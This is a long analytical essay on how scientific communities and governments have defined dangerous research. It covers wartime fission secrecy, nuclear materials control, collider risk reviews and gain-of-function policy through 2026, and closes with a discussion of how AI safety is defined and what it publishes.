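In *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), the American government's official account of the bomb project, Smyth blamed the French refusal on a single letter that the *Physical Review* had received before all the Americans had joined. Weart's explanation is more convincing because he had the French side's papers and recollections.

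On 22 April *Nature* published the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the article convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany wrote to their governments, and official research began in both countries.

### Breit's committee

War stopped most publication on fission in Britain, France and Germany in September 1939, but American journals kept publishing research on it. Szilard asked the US government's uranium committee to do something about secrecy. At its meeting on 27 April 1940, an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

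Szilard had already withheld his calculations for a nuclear reactor in February, and he persuaded a Columbia graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to hold back a doctoral thesis that was in proof. Szilard recognised that this was a lot to ask of someone who had not yet made a name, and proposed a fund to compensate young physicists.

The most valuable secret was probably Anderson and Fermi's finding that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish, but agreed when George Pegram, a senior colleague at Columbia, asked too. German scientists later mismeasured carbon's absorption, gave up on it and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks that publishing the finding might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

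Physicists could withhold only the results they recognised as dangerous. Louis Turner of Princeton agreed to delay a paper predicting that a reactor could turn ordinary uranium into a new element, later named plutonium, that would also split. But on 15 June 1940 the *Physical Review* published an article by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley, who had observed the first step of that process. They were studying elements heavier than uranium and had not seen the connection with fission.

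Their article brought protests from as far away as Britain and helped settle the argument. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had already proposed a censorship committee to the National Research Council. Smyth dates the proposal to April, and Weart to around the beginning of June. Breit wrote to journal editors, asking them to send him doubtful papers on fission. Members of his subcommittee read the papers by post and advised the editors whether to print them. Breit promised that withheld papers would eventually appear with their original dates and a tribute to the authors' public spirit.

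His subcommittee dealt with uranium, but the parent committee covered every field of possible military interest, and its nine members included chemists and a bacteriologist. The rest of physics stayed open in principle, but there was soon little left to publish, because by 1942 nearly three in four American physicists were working on military problems (TIME, *Science Hush-Hushed*, 1942). Smyth also wrote that war work had cut the flow of papers to the committee almost to nothing, so it is hard to judge how well the voluntary scheme worked after its first year or so.

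Weart slightly overstates the physicists' independence in stressing that they ran the scheme without any government participation. Smyth's list of the subcommittee's members includes Lyman Briggs, who directed the National Bureau of Standards and chaired the government's uranium committee. Still, no law required an editor or author to cooperate.

This episode is strong evidence against the idea that fields protect their own work. Physicists decided which research was too dangerous, but they restricted the most exciting research in their own field, and no neighbouring field had to take on work they had avoided. The risk also justified the restriction. Of the five conditions for a burden shift, this case clearly meets only authorship.

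The sacrifice was limited, since physicists gave up publishing but not their experiments, and those inside the circle could still read one another's results. Szilard had used this as an argument in 1939, pointing out that if Columbia kept quiet and Joliot did not, the Americans would know the French results but the French would not know theirs. The physicists also recovered much of the credit. The *Physical Review* printed many of the withheld papers in April 1946, including those on the discovery of plutonium, according to APS News (2024). In *Gregory Breit* (1975), a telephone interview with Weart held by the American Institute of Physics, Breit recalled that many scientists on the wartime project that followed had wanted the work partly to help their postwar careers. This was one man's memory after three decades, and Breit had left the project to work on other weapons.

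Withholding papers could also reveal what it was meant to hide. According to Aidinoff and Kaiser, Soviet physicists noticed that articles on fission had become scarce in the *Physical Review*, took this as confirmation of their suspicions and pressed their government harder to act.

### The Atomic Energy Act and restricted data

Many physicists who had accepted secrecy in wartime campaigned against it afterwards. The founders of what became the Federation of American Scientists argued that there was "no secret to be kept", as the historian Alex Wellerstein recounts in *A tale of openness and secrecy* (Physics Today). In the autumn of 1945, nine physicists at the University of Pennsylvania set out to learn how the bomb worked and publish what they found, but the War Department objected.

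The federation's main aim in Washington was civilian control of atomic energy. It had a small office and one secretary, but the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* lists the League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau and a large federation of trade unions among its allies. In December 1945 Senator Brien McMahon introduced a bill to replace one that many scientists thought too favourable to the army. The first version of McMahon's bill would have let anyone circulate "basic scientific information" and promised "maximum liberality" with related technical information, as quoted in a history from Y-12, the uranium plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee.

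Congress rejected a line between basic science and technology that would have suited physicists, much as the later exemption for fundamental research suited universities. Quist explains in *Security Classification of Information* that legislators found the two kinds of information hard to separate, and that news of Soviet spying in early 1946 made them more anxious. The scientists won a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, but the final law of August 1946 strictly controlled nearly everything known about atomic energy. Wendell Furry, a Harvard physicist who had gone to Washington for a local scientists' association, called the revised bill "terrible but not as bad as it might have been" in The Harvard Crimson's *Furry Fears Military Control in Atomic Bill*.

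The law created a category called restricted data, which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing the materials for them, or using those materials to generate power. A document normally becomes secret only when an official decides that it is, but restricted data is secret from the moment someone produces it, even if that person has no connection to the government. In 1950 the commission asked *Scientific American* to cut several sentences from an article on the hydrogen bomb by Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos. The magazine complied and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed.

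Scientists had more influence over what the government released. In November 1945 General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, asked Richard Tolman, a physical chemist, to chair a committee on what to release. Its seven members were all scientists, including Robert Oppenheimer and Ernest Lawrence. John Manley, a Los Alamos physicist who later served as a reviewer, described the committee's recommendations in *Physics Today* in 1950.

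| Recommendation | Examples |
|---|---|
| Release at once | Most of the chemistry, metallurgy and general physics of uranium, plutonium and other key substances; basic reactor theory; medical research |
| Release when international conditions allow | Nuclear properties of critical isotopes; the working of production plants; theories of weapon efficiency |
| Keep secret until the threat of atomic war recedes | Weapon design; stockpiles; production figures; key technical achievements |

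The physicists do not appear to have been trying to free their own field at others' expense. The committee withheld the nuclear properties of the critical isotopes, which were central to physics, while letting chemists and metallurgists publish much of what they knew about the same substances. It also released fluorine chemistry because industry needed it. Engineers faced the tightest restrictions, since the committee kept nearly all production technology secret, although a working plant design would have helped a rival far more than a general account of how metals behave.

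The committee wrote down its criteria before applying them, and one criterion was whether outsiders could get the same information through theory or minor experiments. It also asked 12 of the companies that had worked on the bomb project for suggestions, so industry had some say. The case for a burden shift is therefore weak, although most of the committee's members wanted more openness. They told Groves that secrecy might be useful if war was likely within five or ten years, but would weaken the country disastrously in twenty.

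The US government lifted secrecy on basic physics slowly after the Second World War. Reviewers had released only about 500 documents by the end of 1946, and many scientists outside the Manhattan Project dismissed them as insignificant, according to the US Energy Department's history *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports*. In September 1948 the Atomic Energy Commission listed areas of research that laboratories could treat as open from the start, including the nuclear physics of most elements lighter than thorium. In June 1950 it adopted the principle that basic science should be free from secrecy unless it related directly to weapons, which was similar to a principle Congress had refused to write into law in 1946.

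### Control of uranium and plutonium

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* imposed controls on knowledge and materials at the same time. It made the government the owner of all plutonium and enriched uranium in the country, and banned private companies from owning plants that could produce them in quantity. Anyone who wanted to transfer or export more than a trivial amount of mined uranium needed a licence. The dates therefore only partly fit one possible explanation of how physicists regained their freedom, which is that governments moved the controls from knowledge to materials, and so from physics to mining, engineering and the fuel industry.

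The Act gave researchers better terms. A university or company could own a research facility that produced these materials, as long as it could not make enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. The Act also required the commission to supply enough material for "widespread independent research", but never enough for one applicant to build a weapon. The exemption was convenient for physicists, but it was based on quantity, which determines whether someone can make a bomb, rather than on who was doing the work.

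The burdens on neighbouring fields differed. Chemists gained from the early release of their results. Mining companies needed licences, but the commission could guarantee them a price for their uranium and waive reporting rules that might discourage prospectors. Many uranium miners later developed lung cancer from radon gas. That was a terrible failure to protect workers, but the harm came from producing uranium rather than from efforts to prevent the spread of weapons.

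The fuel industry has the strongest complaint. The 1946 Act shut private companies out of nuclear power, and a new Act in 1954 let them in only under licence and with limited access to secret data. In the mid-to-late 1960s the commission asked four companies to stop their own research on gas centrifuges, which spin uranium to increase its proportion of uranium-235, the isotope that splits most easily. The companies complied, giving up research they wanted to do. But the request came from a government agency rather than from physicists, and it addressed a real danger, because a plant that enriches uranium for reactor fuel can also make material for a bomb.

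Other countries took on a different burden. Truman (1946) had told McMahon that the new commission should be ready to carry out international agreements on inspection and the production of fissionable material. From 1954 the United States helped other countries build reactors and relied on safeguards, which are checks that nobody has diverted material to weapons. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons must accept inspection of all their nuclear material, but the five recognised weapon states need not. Governments that already had the bomb drafted those terms and exempted their own, more dangerous stockpiles. This resembles a burden shift much more closely than anything the physicists did, but it was the work of governments, so it is weak evidence of how research communities regulate themselves.

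### Were materials the cheapest point of control?

Materials are easier to control than knowledge because a bomb needs kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and making them takes large plants like those at Oak Ridge and at Hanford, Washington. A scientific fact can be copied easily, and other laboratories can rediscover it. Smyth and Tolman had to estimate how easily a fact could be rediscovered when they chose what to put in the official account of 1945. According to Quist's summary, a fact with a real bearing on bomb production could appear only if 15 scientists, no more than five of them senior, could discover it in a college laboratory within a year. Hiding such a fact would delay its discovery elsewhere by perhaps a year, and would also keep it from every American scientist outside the project.

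In 1940, secrecy was the least burdensome precaution, because only a handful of people knew how little carbon absorbed neutrons and keeping the figure secret only delayed their publications. No government could yet have controlled plutonium, because nobody had made any. Control of materials became the better precaution once the basic physics was widely known. The Tolman committee weighed scientific progress against military security without quantifying either, so this comparison can rank the precautions but not measure the difference between them. For the fuel industry, the difference seems large enough to explain the rule, since secrecy about physics would not stop a state that already had enriched uranium. The difference in burden is less useful for explaining the treaty, because inspectors could monitor a plant in a weapon state as easily as one anywhere else.

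### Physicists judge their own colliders

In 1999 physicists had to decide whether one of their own experiments could destroy the Earth. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, would smash gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. After press reports that it might create a black hole, the laboratory's director asked the physicists Wit Busza, Robert Jaffe, Jack Sandweiss and Frank Wilczek to review the danger. Busza also led one of the collider's experiments.

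They paid most attention to strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter containing a type of particle called a strange quark. If a stable strangelet with the wrong properties existed, it might convert the ordinary matter around it. The physicists thought theory alone ruled this out, but added an argument from cosmic rays, the fast particles that arrive from space:

1. Cosmic rays have been hitting the Moon for billions of years, some of them with at least as much energy as the collisions at RHIC.
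2. If such collisions could make a dangerous strangelet, one would probably have consumed the Moon by now.
3. The Moon is still there, so the chance of disaster per collision must be very small.
4. Multiplying the largest chance consistent with the Moon's survival by the number of collisions planned at RHIC gives an upper limit on the risk.

AI Impacts reports that the limit ranged from one in 100,000 to two in 100 billion, depending on the assumptions. One difficulty is that a strangelet made on the Moon would be moving fast and might break up before doing any harm, whereas one made in a head-on collision at RHIC could be nearly at rest. Physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, argued instead that cosmic rays also collide with each other in space, and that slow strangelets from those collisions would fall into stars and make them explode. They used the number of exploding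 stars that astronomers see to calculate a limit of two in 100 million, which they called "safe and stringent".

Adrian Kent, another physicist, objected in 2000 that nobody had justified the word "safe". With six billion people alive, a risk of two in 100 million would mean 120 expected deaths, and no regulator would allow an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. Kent's comparison treats an upper limit as the real risk, which could be far lower. But his objection to the wording is a good one, and the Brookhaven physicists seem to have seen the problem too. They described the limits as "a comfortable margin of error" in their first draft, but in the final version they declined to say what risk would be acceptable.

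CERN commissioned its own reviews of the more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC) in 2003 and 2008. John Ellis, Gian Giudice, Michelangelo Mangano, Igor Tkachev and Urs Wiedemann, most of whom worked at CERN, wrote the 2008 review. They extended the cosmic-ray argument to microscopic black holes. A fast black hole could pass straight through the Earth, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it appears. But white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop one, and astronomers can see many that are very old.

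Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out a more general weakness in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). A calculation gives the risk only if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full risk is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safety argument puts the risk of disaster at two in 100 million, but has a one-in-1,000 chance of containing a serious error. If the risk given an error is one in 10,000, the possibility of error contributes a risk of one in 10 million. This is five times the published figure, so the chance of a mistake matters more than the result of the calculation. Physicists can reduce this problem by finding independent arguments for the same conclusion, as the reviewers did with theory, the Moon and the stars, because all of the arguments would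 have to be wrong for the conclusion to lose its support. Both colliders have since run for years without disaster, but this is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody would have survived a disaster to record it.

The physicists decided what would count as dangerous in a collider experiment and judged their own experiments safe. They did not shift a burden, though, because they asked no neighbouring field to restrict its work or pay for precautions. Any remaining risk fell on everyone alive, and the cosmic-ray evidence gave good reasons to think it tiny. As a remedy, Kent proposed that scientists agree on an acceptable level of risk well before an experiment, and that experts with no stake in it join the debate.

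## When outsiders redraw the line: gain-of-function research

Kent wanted people with no stake in an experiment to help judge its risks. In gain-of-function research, outsiders eventually took over defining what counts as dangerous. Influenza researchers wrote the first restriction on this work in 2012, and it covered only one type of virus. The US government has repeatedly changed which research is restricted since then, and its July 2026 policy applies to any microbe or toxin that can harm people, animals or plants.

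### The ferret experiments and the pause of 2012

H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread easily from person to person. Health officials feared that it might evolve to do so. Laboratories in Rotterdam and Madison made H5N1 spread between ferrets, which influenza researchers commonly use as stand-ins for humans. *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates* explains that the laboratories were looking for genetic signs of spread between mammals, which could help people monitoring the virus in nature.

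In late 2011 the two unpublished papers went to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government on research that others could misuse but had no power to stop publication. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) reports that the board first asked the journals to remove some details. In March 2012 the board reversed its position, voting unanimously in favour of publishing a revised version of one paper and 12 to 6 in favour of publishing the other.

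By then 39 influenza researchers, including both papers' main authors, had agreed to a 60-day pause. CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* quotes the terms. The signers would do no research on highly pathogenic H5N1 that led to viruses more transmissible in mammals, and no experiments with the live viruses already shown to spread between ferrets. These terms still allowed a laboratory to make H5N1 deadlier without making it spread more easily, or to try to make a different virus more transmissible.

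The scientists gave up work they wanted to do, as Berg had in 1971, and extended the pause to a full year, but they also decided when it would end. In January they had said that governments needed time to find solutions. By October, *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended* (Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka, 2012) described the purpose of the pause as explaining the benefits of the work and the precautions already in place. Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who led the two laboratories, thought research should resume wherever governments and institutions had approved it, although regulators still disagreed about containment. A Dutch commission was satisfied with an enhanced version of the second-highest containment level, while Canada's public health agency wanted the highest level for any H5N1 virus able to spread efficiently between people.

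The first official definition was almost as narrow. The NIH showed influenza researchers a draft in December 2012, and its parent, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), issued the final version in February 2013. HHS officials would review any proposal expected to make H5N1 spread through the air between mammals, and would approve it only if it met seven criteria. Epstein considers the most important to be the first, which required that the virus could also arise through natural evolution. A virus that could not would probably threaten people only if scientists made it and it then escaped from their laboratory or someone stole it. HHS added H7N9, another bird flu, in August 2013 after it killed people in China.

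### The funding pause reaches coronavirus researchers

In 2014 leading federal laboratories reported a series of accidents. Staff had shipped live anthrax bacteria that they believed were dead, found vials of smallpox virus that should have been gone for 35 years, and contaminated a mild bird flu with H5N1. None of these accidents involved an attempt to enhance a pathogen, but they led officials to reconsider the riskiest gain-of-function work.

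On 17 October the U.S. Government (2014) stopped new funding for projects that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible between them by the respiratory route. SARS and MERS are severe lung diseases caused by coronaviruses. Officials chose these viruses because they can make people seriously ill and could cause a pandemic.

Coronavirus researchers had not done the ferret experiments or signed the 2012 pause. The announcement surprised many scientists and left them unsure how to proceed, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research*. Some, including Ralph Baric of the University of North Carolina, objected that the definition applied to ordinary medical research. MERS does not make normal mice ill, so scientists had to adapt the virus to mice before testing vaccines and drugs on them. The adapted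 virus met the definition because it was more harmful to a mammal, even if it was no more dangerous to people.

In a set of answers published that November, the U.S. Government (2014) listed what could continue:

- tests on naturally occurring viruses, and surveillance of influenza, unless the work was likely to make a virus more harmful or transmissible;
- experiments on isolated genes that produced no infectious virus;
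- computer modelling.

Vaccine research had no exemption of its own, but the head of a funding agency could allow a project that was "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security". The NIH initially identified 18 projects that might have to stop, and the total eventually reached 21. The agency let ten of them resume, five on MERS and five on influenza.

The influenza researchers did not shift a burden onto the coronavirus researchers in 2014, because the government wrote the definition and restricted influenza work more heavily than before by applying the pause to every influenza virus. The coronavirus researchers can fairly complain that they had little say beforehand. Oddly, accidents with unmodified samples in federal laboratories led to restrictions on a different kind of experiment at universities, although the government also told its own laboratories to stop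 and check their procedures.

### Two groups of scientists

Some of the pressure for a broader line came from scientists. After the accidents of 2014, Marc Lipsitch, then an epidemiologist at Harvard, and others formed the Cambridge Working Group. They wanted researchers to curtail the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until there had been a "quantitative, objective and credible assessment" of the risks and benefits, and a comparison with safer methods.

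The leaders of both ferret studies joined an opposing group, Scientists for Science. Its members argued that research on dangerous pathogens "can be performed safely and is essential". They added that the results are often unexpected, which makes the risks and benefits hard to assess accurately.

Unpredictability is a weak defence of the experiments, because a scientist who cannot foresee the benefits may not foresee the dangers either. Unpredictability is a better argument against relying on one calculation. Neither group was as neutral as Kent wanted. The first included epidemiologists, who would lose little if virologists stopped enhancing viruses, and the second included people whose projects were at stake.

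The government gave the Cambridge group much of the process it wanted. The National Academies held two international symposia, and the contractor Gryphon Scientific delivered a risk-benefit analysis in April 2016. Officials had planned to finish within a year but took more than three. They then adopted a policy closer to the position of Scientists for Science and resumed funding under case-by-case review.

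### Four official definitions, 2014 to 2025

| Date | Drafted by | What it caught | What it exempted | Projects affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2014 | White House | Making influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or transmissible in mammals | Natural viruses, most surveillance, isolated genes, modelling | 21 stopped, of which ten later resumed |
| 2017 | White House and HHS | Enhancing any pathogen likely to spread widely and cause serious disease in people | Natural pathogens, surveillance, vaccine production | A handful reviewed |
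| May 2024 | White House | Enhancing pathogens with pandemic potential, plus a wider class of research open to misuse | Natural pathogens, in the pandemic category | None before its suspension |
| May 2025 | White House | Any of seven results, with any infectious agent or toxin, that could seriously harm society | No type of research as a whole | 40 suspended by the NIH |

In 2017 officials widened the definition by no longer naming particular viruses, but narrowed it by counting only pathogens likely to spread widely in people and by exempting vaccine production. The funding agency decided which proposals to send to the HHS review panel. Britschgi (2025) reported in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research* that the panel reviewed only a handful of experiments and let almost all of them go ahead unchanged. Critics thought the panel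 should also have reviewed NIH-funded work on bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, but NIH officials maintained that this work was outside the definition.

The 2024 policy required special review for more experiments, but Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported that it was narrower than a 2023 proposal. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in the New York Times that Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus and called it clearer than the old guidance. Epstein found it more permissive in one respect, because its drafters had dropped the requirement that an enhanced virus be one that could arise naturally. Britschgi wrote that the Trump administration suspended the policy before it took effect.

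President Trump's order of May 2025 led the NIH to suspend an odd selection of projects. In June the NIH told scientists that dangerous gain-of-function research meant making a disease-causing agent or toxin more harmful or more transmissible, according to guidance from the University of Maine. A month later it suspended 40 projects. About half concerned tuberculosis, which antibiotics can treat and which spreads too slowly to be an obvious pandemic threat. A few involved no pathogen, only the antibodies that people make against deadly viruses. These details come from a *Science* article that the Chinese site Huxiu published in translation as *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026).

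Almost none of the suspended projects were in virology. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University and a longtime critic of gain-of-function research, told Britschgi that the NIH staff responsible for virology grants had "simply nullified" the order by not reporting the projects they oversaw. He believed dozens of studies of SARS, MERS and bird flu met the definition.

If Ebright was right, this is the closest that gain-of-function research comes to shifting a burden onto a neighbouring field. Tuberculosis researchers lost funding, apparently with little say, while people close to virology spared riskier work. But Ebright inferred the staff's motives from the list. The White House had written the definition, and officials may have read a vague order differently without meaning to protect anyone. It therefore remains unproven that the research community drew the line itself.

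### The policy of July 2026

The White House science office approved the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) on 20 July and released it eight days later. It bans federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes:

1. making a biological agent more harmful;
2. disrupting a helpful immune response to it, or the effect of a vaccine;
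3. making it resist useful drugs or other treatments, or evade detection;
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disperse;
5. changing which species or tissues it can infect;
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
7. creating or restoring an eradicated or extinct agent.

An experiment must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals or a loss of farm exports. This second condition excludes the many harmless experiments that change what a microbe can infect. But it leaves much to judgement, since the drafters set no numerical threshold for the harm.

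A footnote to the first outcome adds the creation of mirror organisms, which would be microbes built from mirror images of the molecules of natural life. In theory, they could threaten every form of life on Earth. Huxiu's translation reported that scientists disagreed about whether it was too early for a ban.

A proposal counts as potentially dangerous if relevant experts would expect one of the outcomes with a "non-trivial likelihood". The scientist and the university must then assess its risks and benefits and explain how they will change the experiment to avoid the banned result. A single independent body reviews the proposal for all agencies, normally within 90 days. Its members should include experts in microbiology, medicine, ethics, security and law enforcement. They should have no conflicts of interest, and their names should be disclosed. Agency heads can request a faster review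 for a declared emergency or a project critical to national security.

Scientists still make the first judgement about their own proposals, and the new body advises the agency that makes the final decision. The body may, however, audit up to a quarter of the proposals that scientists have declared harmless. NIH director Jay Bhattacharya's claim in the Wall Street Journal that funders would no longer be able to grade their own homework is therefore only partly true.

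Agencies may not fund any life sciences research in a "country of concern", or research elsewhere abroad by an institution or person of concern. The ban applies regardless of how dangerous the experiment is, so it could end funding for a study of harmless soil bacteria. Before funding research in other countries, an agency must check that the institution meets American safety and security standards.

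Vaccine and surveillance work has no blanket exemption. The drafters wrote that they were not prohibiting essential medical products, but they asked reviewers to weigh the benefits of such work against its risks. Computational research is generally exempt, even if it designs a new organism, until someone proposes to make that organism. The exemption does not apply if an entity of concern is involved.

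Agencies had 120 days to issue detailed guidance under one part of the policy and 180 days under another. In late November, Harvard Medical School was still telling scientists to watch for the guidance on *Immediate*, its page of regulatory updates. Projects the NIH had already flagged were to remain paused until the agency set its own requirements.

### Who has new duties

A 2012 policy on research open to misuse covered 15 dangerous microbes and toxins. The government checked a few hundred projects involving them and found a handful that needed special attention, according to the Washington Examiner's *US issues new rules for university germ research*. Under the 2026 policy, everyone who seeks federal money for life sciences must decide whether a proposal might be dangerous and confirm the answer in writing.

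Veterinary researchers, plant scientists who study crop diseases and microbiologists who study fungi therefore have to make the same declaration as influenza researchers. The drug-resistance outcome is a particular problem for bacteriologists, because they may need to produce resistant bacteria to learn how resistance develops. Synthetic biologists face a ban on mirror organisms, which no one has made yet.

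Universities must set up a review committee of at least five experts, appoint a contact officer and train researchers every year. They must also report privately funded gain-of-function work to their main federal funder, even though the funding ban does not apply to it. A scientist who unexpectedly gets a banned result must stop and notify the authorities within 24 hours. If the scientist fails to recognise and report it, the scientist or the university could lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

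In August 2026 the NIH proposed replacing its recombinant DNA guidelines with a biosafety policy for all biohazards, which would cover natural agents that cause human disease as well as genetically modified ones (NIH, 2026). Scientists who work only with natural pathogens would then come under rules that the molecular biologists at Asilomar originally wrote for themselves. A separate federal policy on screening DNA orders adds further requirements.

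### How virologists and other scientists responded

The American Society for Microbiology (ASM), whose members include many virologists, sent the government a letter about the 2025 order. Many societies signed the letter, including the American Society for Virology. In July 2026, the ASM (2026) supported robust oversight but objected that the new definitions were broad, the penalties high and the difference between "dangerous" and "potentially dangerous" research unclear. Allen Segal, its chief strategy officer, told CIDRAP that the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful research (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

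Virologists have an obvious stake in this argument, but some people without one agree with part of it. Lipsitch, who had wanted stricter rules for more than a decade, said the possible ways of applying the policy ranged "from too permissive to too restrictive" (Reardon, 2026, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thought the drafters meant to discourage all infectious disease research. She also pointed out, as Scientists for Science had in 2014, that scientists do experiments because they cannot always predict the results.

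Hospital infection specialists worried about losing the knowledge gained from such research. In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), one of them, Brenna Doran, asked what gap another committee would fill and who would choose its members. The question about who chooses is fair, because the policy names the areas of expertise but leaves the appointments to the funding agencies.

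### Did the narrow line invite the broad one?

One explanation for the 2026 policy is that influenza researchers brought it on themselves by treating the problem as a single kind of experiment on a single virus, which left people who saw a wider danger to define it. The rival explanation is that the dispute over the origin of COVID-19 would have led to broad rules whatever the researchers had done.

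The timing somewhat supports the first explanation. The Cambridge Working Group called for wider limits in 2014, and the government imposed them that year, more than five years before the pandemic. But the immediate cause of the pause was a run of laboratory accidents, and officials did not justify it by criticising the influenza researchers' definition. The official 2013 framework had also stayed close to that definition, and it did not lead to wider limits at first.

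The evidence that COVID-19 mattered is more direct. *Science* attributed the 2024 rules to the pandemic and to concern about American-funded studies in Wuhan. Britschgi reported that both Bhattacharya and the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had asserted that gain-of-function research created the virus. Other scientists think the evidence points to an animal origin, and the question is unresolved. The dispute also explains well the ban on funding research in countries such as China, which has little to do with the definition of an influenza experiment. In Patnaik (2026), *Beyond Fauci*, Nishant Sirohi connects the unresolved origin to the continuing political scrutiny of Anthony Fauci, who led the NIH's infectious disease institute during the pandemic, and argues that political theatre is bad for biosecurity.

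COVID-19 does not so easily explain why the policy includes tuberculosis, crop diseases and mirror organisms. Its drafters wrote that they were replacing a "list-based approach" with one based on risk, which suggests that they thought the old definitions were too narrow. However, government officials had written those lists. The complaint that funders were reviewing research they themselves funded was about who applied the rules, and a broad definition would not have answered it if the same agency still decided which experiments qualified.

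Other fields give little support to a general rule that outsiders impose broad restrictions when researchers adopt narrow ones. Recombinant DNA researchers restricted themselves severely. Congress never passed a law extending the NIH guidelines to companies, but Cambridge still imposed stricter rules. Physicists agreed in 1940 to withhold nearly everything important about fission, but six years later Congress made far more of their work secret.

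When the people who fund or do the research also decide which projects count as dangerous, and almost none qualify, critics have a reason to distrust them. Critics had that reason with the 2017 review panel, and some of them gained office because of the pandemic. A broader definition in 2012 might have answered part of their criticism, but it could not have settled where COVID-19 came from.

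## Which harms count as AI safety

In the disputes over pathogens, everyone agreed that the rules should prevent epidemics. AI researchers disagree about which harms the rules should prevent. Research on catastrophes that future systems might cause, such as an attack with a biological weapon or humans losing control of AI, is usually called AI safety. Research on discrimination, lost privacy and poor working conditions linked to systems already in use is usually called AI ethics. The names matter because governments that want advice on "AI safety" will tend to ask the people who use that label.

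### A broad definition and a narrower practice

*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) examines the simplest definition, under which a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. This definition covers both algorithmic bias and bioterrorism, but it leaves out some moral questions, such as who has the right to use AI to make decisions about other people.

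Harding and Kirk-Giannini expected many safety researchers to accept this definition if asked, but found that they often work with a narrower one, centred on catastrophes from future systems. For example, one influential research agenda defined the field "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". Their evidence is prominent statements like this one, which show that the narrow usage is common but not how common.

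Supporters of the broad definition argued mainly that severe and ordinary harms often have the same cause. For example, a language model can produce both hate speech and bomb instructions because of what was in the text it learned from. They also worried that a narrow definition would let companies talk about safety while resisting effective regulation.

One objection to broadening the field is that it might neglect catastrophes. Harding and Kirk-Giannini replied that work on catastrophes would keep its priority if it prevented more harm than the alternatives, though they suspected it would not. Their reply assumes a field that ranks every project by the harm it can be expected to prevent, and nobody can do that reliably for events that have never happened. They are therefore comparing the real field with an ideal one, the same kind of comparison that Coase criticized.

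### What safety researchers publish

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed mostly peer-reviewed research up to November 2023. They searched two databases for papers on AI or machine learning that used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and added papers connected to 11 influential ones. They kept 383 of the 2,783 candidates and sorted them into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, meaning errors caused by messy or unusual data. The smallest, on undesirable behaviour, included the few papers about existential risks such as human extinction. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh concluded that AI safety is a broad field that continues ordinary safety engineering.

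Some of that breadth comes from the search terms, since "robust" brings in many engineering papers that have little to do with the dispute. The review also left out online forums and most preprints (papers posted online before peer review), where AI safety research often appears first.

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, November 2026), a much larger study, reached a less flattering result. It analysed 69,290 papers accepted between 2020 and 2025 by ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. A language model used each paper's title and abstract to classify it as ethics, safety, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning. A second pass removed papers for which ethics or safety was only a side issue, leaving 4,226 on ethics and 2,182 on safety.

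Safety papers rose from 0.5 per cent of the total in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025, when they overtook ethics papers. Three topics made up 72 per cent of safety papers: interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training (teaching a model to behave as intended). Fairness and discrimination accounted for 42 per cent of ethics papers, and most of another 23 per cent were about privacy. Labour was a small topic even in ethics, with 58 papers. Safety and ethics papers also used different evidence.

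| | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Mention harm to people or social groups | 11% | 78% |
| Use automated measurements | 94% | 69% |
| Study people directly | 1% | 11% |
| Use evidence from deployed systems | 1% | 5% |
| Audit a system | 0.4% | 5% |

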